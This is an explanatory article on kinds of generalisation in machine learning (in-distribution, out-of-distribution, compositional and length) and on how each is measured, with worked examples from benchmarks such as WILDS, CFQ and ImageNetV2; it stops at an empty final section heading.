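# In-distribution, out-of-distribution and compositional generalisation in machine learning, and how to choose which to target

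## What generalisation means and how its kinds differ

In machine learning, generalisation is the ability of a trained model to perform well on cases outside its training data. Instead of writing rules by hand, engineers give the model examples, such as labelled photographs or sentences with their translations, and adjust it until its answers match the ones provided. Matching those examples is of little use by itself, because the model has to handle new cases. A spam filter, for instance, has to classify emails that arrive after it was trained.

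For decades, most researchers in natural language processing (NLP) tested generalisation by shuffling the available data, training a model on one part and testing it on the rest, as described in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022). By 2022, large models scored extremely well on almost every language-understanding test of this kind. Yet many studies found that models with top scores did poorly on text from another genre, new combinations of familiar words, or sentences longer than those in training. The word "generalisation" covers several abilities, and a model can have some of them without the others.

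### Risk and the generalisation gap

Suppose a team wants a model to name the animal in a photograph. The animals are cows, camels, wolves and dogs, photographed in pastures, deserts, snow and streets. X is a photograph and Y is the correct answer. A *distribution*, P(X,Y), is the process that produces photographs with their answers, described by how probable each pair is. Its *support* is the set of pairs to which it gives any probability. Photographs are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d., when they all come from the same distribution and no photograph makes another more or less likely. Ten frames of one cow from a single burst are not independent. If the team changes cameras halfway through, the photographs are no longer identically distributed.

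To score a model f, the team needs a *loss*, a number for how bad an answer is. The simplest choice is 0 for right and 1 for wrong. The *risk* is the average loss over everything the distribution could produce:

R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

Here E stands for the expected value, or long-run average. With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is simply the error rate. Nobody can calculate it, because nobody has every possible photograph. What the team can calculate is the *empirical risk*, the average over the n photographs it does have:

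R̂(f) = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Plain training searches for the model with the smallest empirical risk, R̂(f), so its technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The *generalisation gap* is R(f) − R̂(f). A model that misnames 1% of its training photographs and 6% of all the photographs the process could produce has a gap of five percentage points.

A low training error by itself shows little about how a model will perform on new data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a demonstration on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. If every training label is replaced with a random one, a standard neural network still drives its training loss to zero, but its test error is 90%, the same as guessing. Evidence of generalisation therefore has to come from fresh examples produced by the right process. According to the *White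 Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the average loss over a dataset is a good approximation of the true risk if the examples are independent observations from the same joint distribution.

That "same" carries a lot of weight. Suppose the photographs the model meets in use come from another distribution, Q. Its error there splits into three parts:

error on Q = training error + (error on P − training error) + (error on Q − error on P)

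More photographs from P will usually shrink the first bracket. They need not do anything for the second.

### Twelve pairs out of sixteen

Four animals and four places make sixteen pairs. The team has training photographs of twelve. Later, someone also sends in pictures from a beach.

| | Pasture | Desert | Snow | Street | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | training | missing | training | training | new place |
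| Camel | training | training | missing | training | new place |
| Wolf | training | training | training | missing | new place |
| Dog | missing | training | training | training | new place |

New photographs of the twelve training pairs, from the same cameras and in the same proportions, test *in-distribution* (ID) generalisation. Under the usual definition, given in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2021), the process that produces the test examples is indistinguishable from the one that produced the training examples. Arjovsky's example is a model that learns from United Nations documents and then translates other United Nations documents. If it translates ordinary users' texts, with different word frequencies or more colloquial phrasing, the problem is *out-of-distribution* (OOD).

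Under this definition, OOD covers everything that is not ID, from a slightly different mix of words to an entirely different environment. Arjovsky adds that the general problem is unsolvable without assumptions, since no method would work on test data unrelated to the training data. Each named kind of shift is an assumption about what stays the same while the rest changes.

### What moves and what stays put

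The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer given the photograph, and P(X|Y) is the probability of each photograph given the answer.

Under *covariate shift*, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. The shift to beach photos is an example, provided that cows on sand are still labelled as cows. It is also a *domain shift*, which is a change in the source or setting of the data. Doubling the share of snow scenes would also be a covariate shift, though it would add no new setting.

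Under *label shift*, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. For example, dogs become more common and wolves rarer, but both look the same as before and appear in the same mix of places. This can change the best prediction for a given photograph. Suppose wolves and dogs are the only classes, training has equal numbers of each, and a certain blurred grey shape is three times as likely in a photograph of a wolf as in one of a dog. The right estimate is then a 75% chance of wolf. In a town where dogs outnumber wolves nine to one, the odds fall from 3:1 to 3:9, so the right estimate drops to 25% and the best answer changes from wolf to dog.

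*Concept shift* is a change in P(Y|X) that comes from the rule itself. The team used to label wolf-dog crosses "dog", and a new regulation files them under "wolf". Here more skill at the old task only makes the model more reliably wrong. Hupkes and colleagues observe that if one photograph has the answer "dog" in training and "wolf" in the test, nobody can say which reply a model that generalises well ought to give. One remedy they describe is to put the missing context into the input. The phrase "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software and praise for mascara, and a tag that names the product removes the contradiction. The team could likewise stamp each photograph with the rule in force. (Readers of their paper need some care with names. What they call "label shift" is this change in P(Y|X), which much of the literature calls concept shift.)

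In a *subpopulation shift*, the same groups appear in training and in use, but in different proportions. An example would be wolves in snow going from 2% of the photographs in training to 20% in use, with the same twelve pairs in both.

### New regions and broken correlations

Even when the labelling rule stays fixed, the inputs can change in two ways, and *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for each. Both involve features that do not determine the answer, which in the animal example means the place. *Diversity shift* comes from feature values that occur only in the training data or only in the test data, like the beach. *Correlation shift* comes from values that occur in both but go with different answers. If most pasture photographs in the training data show cows, "pasture means cow" is a *spurious correlation*, a link that holds in the training data and can fail elsewhere.

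Let p describe training and q describe use, and let z run over the places. For separate categories like these, the integrals that Ye and colleagues write become sums:

diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over places found on one side only

correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z) × q(z)) × Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, over places found on both sides, with the inner sum over the answers y

Diversity shift and correlation shift both run from 0 to 1. If the beach supplies 40% of the photographs in use and none in training, and the old places supply the rest, diversity shift is ½ × 0.4 = 0.2. If every photograph in use comes from the beach, diversity shift is 1. For correlation shift, suppose pasture makes up a quarter of the photographs both in training and in use. In training its animals are 80% cows, 10% camels and 10% wolves; in use they are 20%, 40% and 40%. The differences add up to 1.2, so pasture contributes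 ½ × 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.15, and the other places add their own shares. The square root gives little weight to a feature that rarely appears.

Ye and colleagues estimated the two quantities for existing OOD datasets and found that most had a lot of one and little of the other. Surprisingly, they also found a non-trivial correlation shift between ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and its variant ImageNet-V2, even though people can barely tell the two apart by eye.

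The distinction is still in use. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) base their OOD tests for tabular data entirely on diversity shift. They create the unseen regions by removing data from the interior of each dataset, so new inputs need not lie at its edge. They describe diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, but it seems safer to treat the two as overlapping, because extra snow scenes are a covariate shift with no unseen region.

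*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) draws nearly the same distinction using the example of an office. A face-recognition model faces a "cross-domain" problem when it first sees a colleague in party costume. If the colleague wears a workmate's jacket, the problem is "cross-bias", because the jacket was previously a cue for the workmate. (The book adds an adversarial kind, in which the colleague wears a mask to fool the system.) In the jacket case, the person and the jacket are both familiar, and only their combination is new.

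### Composition and its support condition

*Compositional generalisation* is success on new combinations of parts that each occurred in training. A cow in the desert is such a combination if the training data included cows and deserts but never the two together. The definition needs to state precisely what counts as having "occurred".

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) defines compositional shift for attributes that come in categories. Let z be the pair (animal, place). The training set covers twelve values of z. The *product set* contains all sixteen pairs that combine an animal seen in training with a place seen in training. A shift is compositional if photographs x of any pair in the product set look as they would have looked in training, so that p(x|z) = q(x|z), and if the test set includes some pairs missing from training but none outside the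 product set. Mahajan and colleagues contrast this with the better-studied problem in which every group appears in training but some are rare.

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, give a version that also covers continuous attributes such as size or position. Training distribution P has *compositional support* with respect to test distribution Q if, for every component k,

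supp P(zₖ) = supp Q(zₖ)

The condition requires each component, taken alone, to have the same set of values in training as in the test. If training has small and large animals but no medium ones, the condition fails and the task becomes interpolation. If training has no large animals, the task becomes extrapolation.

Which four pairs are missing matters as much as how many. If the team had lost all four snow pairs instead, it would still have twelve pairs, but snow would never appear in training and would be a new domain, like the beach. If it had lost all four camel pairs, the answer "camel" would never have appeared in training.

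The twelve training cells in the table are ID. The four missing cells lie outside the training support but inside the product set, and the beach column lies outside both. Compositional and domain generalisation are therefore both special cases of OOD generalisation. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero et al., 2025) calls compositional generalisation "a specific type of OOD generalization". The two still differ, because a model that had learned to ignore pasture, desert, snow and street could name the animal in all four missing pairs and fail on the beach.

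Compositional support makes a test one of compositional generalisation, but it does not guarantee that a model will succeed. Suppose a training set contains only four pairs: cow in pasture, camel in desert, wolf in snow and dog in street. Every animal and every place occurs, so the condition holds, but a model can get every training example right from the place alone. Mucsányi and colleagues call this a diagonal dataset, and nothing in it shows whether the task is to name animals or places. *AnyGoal* (2026), which studies world models (learned simulators that predict how a scene changes after an action), makes the general point that predictors that agree everywhere on the training support may disagree on new combinations. For example, in Wiedemer and colleagues' experiment with images of two simple shapes, an ordinary network reconstructed the training combinations almost perfectly but did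 worse than a constant guess over the full range of combinations.

How much coverage is enough depends on what one assumes about the way parts combine. Mahajan and colleagues assume that each attribute contributes its own separate term to the log-probability of the image, up to a normalising constant. Under that assumption, the pairs within reach are those one can get by adding and subtracting training pairs, with weights that sum to one:

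cow in desert = cow in pasture − camel in pasture + camel in desert

The pasture and camel terms cancel, and all three pairs on the right are among the twelve training pairs. The same method works for the other three missing pairs. No such sum exists for the diagonal dataset, because each animal appears only in its own place.

Some new combinations are also further from the training data than others. If time of day is a third attribute, a cow in the desert at night is only slightly new when training included cows in the desert by day, but much newer when no training photograph combined any two of cow, desert and night. Camposampiero and colleagues rank generalisation tasks by how many attributes a test case must share with its nearest training case. Extrapolation to unseen values is the lowest level, ID generalisation is the highest, and compositional generalisation covers the levels between.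 Across more than 5,000 training runs, accuracy mostly rose with the level. Two papers that both report "compositional generalisation" may therefore have tested tasks of very different difficulty.

### Why length is a partly separate matter

*Length generalisation* is success on longer inputs, or more reasoning steps, than training contained. *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (Ahuja and Mansouri, 2024) defines both length and compositional generalisation. Its example is a model that learns to multiply two numbers between 0 and 1 from training pairs that fill only a diamond in the middle of the unit square. The corners of the square test compositional generalisation, because training includes 0.9 in each position but never in both at once. Multiplying three numbers tests length generalisation. Both tests are OOD because their inputs fall outside the training support.

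Input length and novelty of combination can vary independently. Suppose the photographs show several animals, which the model must list from left to right, and no training photograph shows more than three. A row of six cows is longer than anything in training but combines nothing new. A wolf next to a camel is a new combination of familiar length if the two never appeared together in training. In *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) treat the complexity of the solution as a third quantity, distinct from the other two. Their example is the string "aaaaa…", which may be too long for a model but takes no reasoning. A short logic puzzle, by contrast, can need many steps.

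Compositional and length generalisation overlap when the parts being combined are operations. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses letter puzzles with two such operations. One moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, turning APPL into NCCY, and the other moves the first letter to the end, turning NCCY into CCYN. If a model has been trained on each operation only separately, doing one after the other is both a new combination and a longer chain.

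Linguists distinguish *systematicity*, the ability to recombine known parts and rules, from *productivity*, the ability to handle sequences longer than those in training. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) tests each separately. It is less settled whether either skill leads to the other. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) argues that productivity does not by itself entail systematic composition. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) conjectures that whether systematicity brings productivity depends on how strong the systematicity is. A model that can recombine words only in grammatical positions they held in training would gain no productivity, because a sentence of unseen length must put at least one word in a new position, whereas a model without that limit would gain full productivity. Since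 this is a conjecture, a project that needs a model to handle long inputs should not assume that compositional ability will provide this.

### The GenBench taxonomy

The kinds of generalisation described so far concern the relation between two sets of data. Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 NLP papers, containing 619 generalisation experiments, to build a scheme for classifying whole experiments. The scheme, GenBench, has five axes.

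| Axis | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | why anyone runs the test | practical, cognitive, intrinsic, fairness |
| Generalisation type | which ability the test is after | compositional, structural, across tasks, across languages, across domains, robustness |
| Shift type | what changes in the distribution | covariate, label (their sense), full, assumed, multiple |
| Shift source | where the difference comes from | naturally occurring, partitioned natural data, generated shift, fully generated data |
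| Shift locus | between which stages it falls | train–test, fine-tune train–test, pretrain–train, pretrain–test, multiple |

"Structural" tests check only whether a model handles grammatical form, regardless of how it interprets the meaning. A "full" shift changes both P(X) and P(Y|X). "Assumed" is for studies that claim a shift without checking for one, often because the training data is not public; according to GenBench's website, the label is included "hopefully temporarily". The source axis records how much control the experimenter has, ranging from hardly any, with natural corpora of two periods, to complete control, with fully generated data.

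The last axis matters most for current models, which are typically *pretrained* on a huge general collection and then *fine-tuned* on a smaller one for the task. Suppose the animal team fine-tunes a model that first learned from photographs across the web. The cow in the desert is not among the twelve pairs, but it may be common in the pretraining data. A good score then shows that pretraining plus fine-tuning can handle the case, but not whether the model did so by combining familiar parts. To interpret the score, a reader needs to know about the pretraining data as well as the fine-tuning split.

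To make such gaps visible, Hupkes and colleagues propose an *evaluation card*, a form on which authors mark where each experiment falls on the five axes. The animal team's card would list practical motivation, compositional type, covariate shift, partitioned natural data and fine-tune train–test locus. The card standardises how researchers describe a test, but it doesn't help them choose which test to run, and the review found "no real agreement on what kind of generalisation is important" for NLP models. Part of the reason is that researchers differ in motivation, the first axis. Someone who wants a product to keep working on next year's data and someone who wants to know whether a network learns language as people do will both say they study generalisation, yet each can reasonably ignore the other's results.

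## How each kind is measured

To measure generalisation, a team trains a model on some examples and tests it on others. Which examples the team holds back for the test determines which kind of generalisation the score measures. The animal photographs can be split in at least seven ways.

| Design | What the team tests on | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | a random fifth of its photographs | more of the same |
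| New test set | photographs gathered later by the same recipe | more of the same, if the recipe really repeats |
| Held-out domain | every photograph from certain cameras | new cameras |
| Split by time | everything after a certain date | the period that follows training |
| Scores by group | each animal-and-place pair separately | changes in proportions |
| Held-out combinations | all cows in deserts | new pairs of familiar parts |
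| Held-out lengths | photographs with more than three animals | longer answers |

### Random splits and newly collected test sets

For a random split, the team shuffles its photographs and sets some aside for testing. Both parts come from the same process, so the result is an ID score. With 10,000 independent test images, the 95% margin of error on accuracy is at most about one percentage point either way. Researchers have also used random splits to measure real progress. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with hand-marked grammar, automatic parsers' scores rose from above 80% at the end of the twentieth century to as much as 96% by 2020, according to Hupkes and colleagues. But if frames of one cow from a single burst end up in both parts, this data leakage means the test partly measures memory.

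A test set can also become less reliable with reuse, because researchers who tune their models against the same images for years may end up fitting those particular images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether this had happened to ImageNet after almost ten years of heavy use. They built a new test set of 10,000 images, ImageNetV2, by following the original method. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, used the documented search queries, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions. The best model classified 82.9% of the old test images correctly, but only 72.2% of the new ones. Across models, accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points.

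To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference into parts. With P for the original process and P′ for its replica,

new test error − old test error = (error on P − old test error) + (error on P′ − error on P) + (new test error − error on P′)

The last bracket is sampling error, about one point at most. The first bracket, the effect of tuning to the old images, appears small. If it were large, recent models, which had been tuned the most, should have gained little on the new images. Instead, each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the models barely changed. That leaves the middle bracket, the difference between the processes that produced the two test sets. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracies returned almost to their old levels.

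ImageNetV2 was a careful attempt to repeat ImageNet's collection process, but Ye and colleagues measured a correlation shift between the two datasets. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) still lists ImageNetV2 as an in-distribution test. Which label fits is a matter of judgement, and a paper that uses such a test set should say how it was collected.

### Held-out domains, periods and groups

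To learn about new places, a team has to hold back whole places. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, built ten datasets on this principle, with tasks that range from identifying wildlife to completing computer code. They treat the data as a mixture of domains, each with its own distribution P_d and a weight q_d:

P = Σ q_d × P_d

A test of domain generalisation uses only domains that were absent from training, while a test of subpopulation shift uses the training domains in different proportions.

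One of the ten datasets, Camelyon17, contains small patches of tissue from five Dutch hospitals, and the task is to predict whether a patch contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies data for validation (choosing between versions of the model), and a fifth supplies the final test data. After plain training, a network correctly classified 93.2% of held-out patches from the three training hospitals and 70.3% of patches from the fifth.

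A split by time is the same design with periods as the domains. In a WILDS dataset of satellite images, the model learns to classify land use from images taken before a certain year and then has to classify later ones. A random split would let it train on the future. The same dataset also tests subpopulation shift, because Koh and colleagues report accuracy for the region where the model does worst. That is *worst-group accuracy*:

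worst-group accuracy = the lowest accuracy on any one group

Accuracy on the worst group can be far below the average. One model for detecting toxic online comments was right 92.2% of the time overall but only 56.0% of the time on its worst group. The measure suits a small number of large groups, because with thousands of small ones the lowest score mostly reflects chance. For product reviews by 2,586 users, Koh and colleagues instead report the accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile.

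The drops in WILDS are real, but they do not show how common such drops are, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with large drops. They left out the shifts they found to do little harm, including object recognition for self-driving cars across locations and sentiment classification of Amazon reviews across product categories.

### Why three hospitals are a sample of three

Suppose a team tests its tumour detector on 10,000 images from three new hospitals and finds an accuracy of 80%. If the images were 10,000 independent draws, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), or 0.4 points, and the 95% interval would be about 79% to 81%. That interval is right for further images from the same three hospitals. It gives very little information about accuracy at a fourth hospital, because the images within a hospital share their staining, scanner and patients.

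For the question of new hospitals, the variation between hospitals has to enter the formula. Let s be the standard deviation of accuracy from one hospital to another, H the number of hospitals, n the number of images and p the accuracy:

standard error ≈ √(s²/H + p(1 − p)/n)

With s at 8 points and H at 3, the standard error is 4.6 points. Collecting a hundred times as many images from the same hospitals would leave it at 4.6. Because the team must estimate s from three values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.3 instead of the usual 2, so the interval is 80% plus or minus 20 points. If the 10,000 images came from thirty hospitals, the interval would be about plus or minus 3 points.

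A spread of 8 points is plausible. In Camelyon17, the same network scored 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Some of that difference comes from the design, since Koh and colleagues picked the fifth hospital because its slides looked the most distinctive, and stopped training when the model did best on the fourth. Even so, they conclude that testing at a single new hospital may not be enough. The 85,054 patches in their final test come from only ten slides at one hospital.

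The same arithmetic applies to other units. For example, splitting the data at one date gives one sample of a transition from past to future, no matter how many photographs fall on either side.

### Held-out combinations and lengths

With four animals and four places, a team can leave some pairs out of the training data. Sentences are harder because each contains many overlapping combinations of words and structures. Earlier benchmarks, including some tests on SCAN (a set of simple commands to translate into actions), split the data by one visible property, such as length. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) replaced this with a general measure. They applied it to CFQ, a collection of 239,357 questions, many about films, that a model must translate into database queries.

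They generated each question from explicit rules. The rules are the *atoms*, and the ways in which rules combine within a question are the *compounds*. A good test of composition keeps the atoms about equally frequent in training and test while making the compounds as different as possible. If the atoms changed too, a low score might only mean that the model had seen too little of some word. Let p be the frequency of each item in the training data and q its frequency in the test data:

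atom divergence = 1 − Σ p^0.5 × q^0.5

compound divergence = 1 − Σ p^0.1 × q^0.9

Both run from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with nothing in common. A small example has two question frames, "Who …?" and "Did Nolan …?", and two verbs, "direct" and "produce". The test set contains only two of the four combinations, and there are two possible training sets.

| Combination | Training set A | Training set B | Test set |
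|---|---|---|---|
| Who + direct | 50% | 45% | 0% |
| Did Nolan + produce | 50% | 45% | 0% |
| Who + produce | 0% | 5% | 50% |
| Did Nolan + direct | 0% | 5% | 50% |

Each frame and each verb makes up half of its kind in every column, so atom divergence is 0 for both training sets. Set A shares no combination with the test, so every term in the sum is zero and compound divergence is 1. For set B the sum is 2 × 0.05^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 = 0.79, and compound divergence drops to 0.21. With exponents of 0.5 it would have been 0.68. Keysers and colleagues chose 0.1 because they consider it more important whether a combination occurs in training at all than how often. (In CFQ itself the compounds also include larger structures, with weights to avoid counting a structure again inside a bigger one.)

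To build the split, an algorithm starts with empty training and test sets and adds questions to them in turn, each time choosing the one that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes a question to avoid getting stuck. Keysers and colleagues kept atom divergence at or below 0.02 and reached a compound divergence of about 0.7. Three network designs of the time scored 97% to 99% on a random split of CFQ and 15% to 19% on these *maximum compound divergence* splits. Both kinds of split had about 96,000 training questions. Across splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy.

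The choice of split affects scores here, as the choice of hospital did. Many different splits can have the same divergence. Keysers and colleagues built three, and on the first, the networks scored 29% to 37%, about twice their average over all three.

A length split requires only a length threshold, with shorter examples used for training and longer ones for testing. For CFQ, Keysers and colleagues trained on queries with up to seven conditions and tested on longer ones. But the longer queries also contained new combinations and a slightly different mix of rules. Compound divergence rose from 0 to 0.18 and atom divergence rose to 0.03, and the networks did worse than the compound divergence alone would predict. A low score on such a split therefore does not show whether length was the obstacle. To isolate length, a team would have to build longer cases from combinations already in the training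 data, as with the row of six cows.

### The objection from pretraining, and a test of rules

All of these splits depend on the team knowing what the model has seen. In *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) argue that teams no longer have this knowledge for large language models (LLMs), because pretraining may have included the held-out combinations, such as the cow in the desert. They add that these tests check only the model's answers, which reveal little about whether it has learned how the parts combine.

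Their alternative drops the split altogether. The model sees every example of a small task and has to write a program that reproduces them all. In the experiments, a string of four letters determines a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars. Each position in the string has two possible letters and controls four cells, so there are sixteen strings. A program that has found the structure needs eight entries, each linking one letter to four cells, for a size of 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A program that merely lists the examples needs sixteen entries of four letters and sixteen cells, for a size of 320. Every wrong grid adds 20, as if the program had to list that example too. With L for the total, held between 40 and 320, the score is

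C = 100 × (320 − L) / 280

Xu and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 when each letter controlled one row of the grid, but 0.7 when each letter controlled four scattered cells. The second score was low because o3-mini had mostly copied out the examples. Its programs still got almost every grid right, so a test of answers alone would have rated them nearly perfect.

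The objection to splits seems right for any model whose pretraining data is not public, but it is less clear that the new test can replace them. The test measures whether a model can find and state a compositional rule. It does not measure success on new combinations, because the model is shown every combination, and a model might handle new ones well without being able to write down the rule. The result is still useful alongside a score on held-out cases.

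### What to compare an OOD score with

An OOD score means little without a baseline, but comparing it with the model's in-distribution score doesn't separate the effect of the shift from a difference in difficulty. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model trained to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields and tested on photographs of North American ones. If it does worse on the test photographs, the shift may be to blame. Wheat may also grow more densely in the North American fields, which would make the heads harder for any model to find, even one trained there.

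To separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the test set, a team can keep the test set fixed and change the training set. Ideally they would train a second model entirely on target data, but there is rarely enough of it. Koh and colleagues often compromised by mixing some target data into the training set and testing on the rest. When they moved one of the ten slides from Camelyon17's fifth hospital into training, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so at least half of the apparent drop was due to the shift and not to difficult slides. When there are hundreds of domains and the test domains are chosen at random, as with the 323 wildlife cameras in WILDS, the training and test domains should be about equally hard, and the ordinary baseline is enough.

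Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, give a clean example with tabular data. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year from the US census records in the Adult Income dataset. They set aside a random fifth of the records as the test set, then trained a logistic regression model once on the remaining records (matched training) and once on the same records without anyone under 28 (shifted training). They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, so guessing gives 0.5. On the same test set, the AUC was 0.809 after matched training and 0.414 after shifted training.

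The test records were identical, so their difficulty cannot explain the fall. Removing the young also shrank the training set, which might explain some of it, but the paper does not give the number of examples left. A third model, trained on an equally small random sample, would have separated the effect of having fewer examples from the effect of removing the young. The fit also seems to have been fragile, since a mild penalty on large coefficients raised the AUC from 0.414 to 0.510.

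### Re-splitting an existing corpus

A team without data from new places can still create shifts inside the data it has. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) do this with two functions. A *characterisation function* describes each example by a chosen property, and a *splitting function* selects which values of that property to hold back. They built three benchmarks from about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes, in which a model has to predict where vehicles will go next. The first holds back the 15% of scenes with the most road users who have no influence on the car's behaviour. The second holds back the 15% with the highest safety-relevance score. The third groups the scenes by road layout and holds back the most distinct groups.

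The table gives the average change across five models between validation scenes like those in training and the held-out scenes.

| Held-out scenes | Error in final position | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Many irrelevant road users | +21% | −22% |
| High safety relevance | +11% | +26% |
| Distinct road layouts | +13% | −5% |

All four rows come from one corpus and the same five model designs. Crowded scenes look most worrying when judged only by position error, but judging by collisions shifts the concern to the safety-relevant scenes.

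The shift does not explain all of these differences, although Navarro and colleagues attribute them all to it. The test scenes also vary in difficulty from row to row. The simplest of the five models, which takes neither the map nor other vehicles as input, had a final-position error 4.6% smaller on the distinct road layouts than on familiar ones, probably because those roads are mostly straight. In the crowded benchmark, the researchers selected the test scenes and also removed the irrelevant road users from them.

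Still, the table shows why "robust to distribution shift" is an incomplete claim. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same view for agents that learn by trial and reward. A shift can affect the agent's starting situation, what it observes, how its actions are carried out, how the environment responds or what earns a reward. They found that the ranking of methods changed depending on which of these shifted. They ask researchers to state which part changed and whether it changed before or during deployment.

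### Gaps, drops and effective robustness

The simplest summary of two accuracies is the gap between them, and the relative drop divides that gap by the ID accuracy:

gap = ID accuracy − OOD accuracy

relative drop = gap / ID accuracy

On Camelyon17, accuracy falls from 93.2% in-distribution to 70.3% out-of-distribution, a gap of 22.9 points and a relative drop of 25%. The same result sounds worse as an error rate, which more than quadruples from 6.8% to 29.7%. A report should give both accuracies so that readers can calculate whichever figure they need.

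A model can have a small gap because it performs poorly even without a shift. In the traffic study, Navarro and colleagues ranked models by *quality*, their performance relative to the simplest model, and by *stability*, how well they maintained their original performance under a shift. The two rankings were nearly opposite. The simplest model came last on quality but first on stability, since it had little performance to lose.

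The gap between ID and OOD scores can also mislead when the two test sets differ in difficulty. In *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to work out the rule behind a few examples before answering. The model scored 29.3% on ID tasks and 53.3% on OOD tasks before training, and 64.7% and 63.0% afterwards. Training added about 35 points on familiar kinds of task but only about 10 on new ones, so the final gap of under two points makes the transfer look more complete than it was.

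*Effective robustness* handles the problem differently, by asking whether a model does better under shift than its ID accuracy would lead one to expect:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy expected from ID accuracy

The expected value comes from a line fitted to many ordinary models. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues found

expected new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Their best model, with 82.9% on the old images, should get 71.8% on the new ones. It got 72.2%, so its effective robustness is 0.4 points. AlexNet, a much older network with 56.5% on the old images, should get 42.5% on the new ones. It got 44.0%, so its effective robustness is 1.5 points. AlexNet has both the larger gap between old and new accuracy and the higher effective robustness, though with 10,000 images neither effective robustness figure is far from zero. The measure depends on which models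 are used to fit the line. It also assumes accuracy on the line, the near-linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy across models, and means little where that relation fails.

### Choosing a model without using the target

A team usually trains many versions of a model, with different methods, settings and random starting points, and has to pick one. Which version it picks can depend on the data it uses to compare them. For Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues compared plain training with three methods that use the hospital labels (CORAL, IRM and Group DRO). The figures are accuracies in per cent.

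| Method | Training hospitals, held-out patches | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 93.2 | 84.9 | 70.3 |
| CORAL | 95.4 | 86.2 | 59.5 |
| IRM | 91.6 | 86.2 | 64.2 |
| Group DRO | 93.7 | 85.5 | 68.4 |

A team that validates on ID data, the held-out patches from the training hospitals, would pick CORAL, which does worst of the four methods at the fifth hospital. Validating on the fourth hospital gives a tie between CORAL and IRM. A team would pick plain training only if it looked at the fifth hospital's results, and that hospital would then no longer be unseen.

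Validation on a held-out domain seems the best rule when the model must work in a new place. Koh and colleagues used it, and for plain training it gave better results at the fifth hospital than validation on ID data. However, it leaves one fewer domain for training, and a single validation hospital is a sample of one. Even with the method and settings fixed, runs of plain training that differed only in their random starting point had a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the fifth hospital. Some runs did well there, but there was no reliable way to identify them from the training and validation data. Koh and colleagues therefore ask for results from ten such runs on this dataset.

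For new combinations, Keysers and colleagues recommend tuning on a random split rather than a shifted validation set, and they tuned their own networks this way. Tuning on data with the same compound divergence as the test would leak information about the test into the hyperparameters. The score would then show how well an architecture can be made to generalise in one known way, whereas they wanted to measure how well a model generalises in ways not known in advance.

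Tuning on target data is legitimate when the team will have labelled target data in practice. A hospital that plans to label 500 of its own slides before switching the system on can use some of them to choose the model and the rest to test it. The team should report the score as performance at that hospital after local tuning, not as evidence about unseen hospitals.

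## The case for in-distribution performance on broader data

When the animal team learns that its model will be used on photographs from a beach, it can look for a training method that generalises to unseen places, or it can collect photographs from a beach and train on them. One school of thought favours collecting the data. It holds that a team should gather data until the training distribution covers the cases the model will handle in use, train on all of it with a standard method, and test on a random sample of cases from use.

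A test score supports a guarantee about the model's performance with almost no assumptions, provided the test cases come from the distribution the model will face. If they come from another distribution, any guarantee needs further assumptions, which the team usually cannot check. The team can, however, change its training data, and several experiments suggest that much of the robustness of robust models comes from the data they were trained on.

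### What a held-out test guarantees

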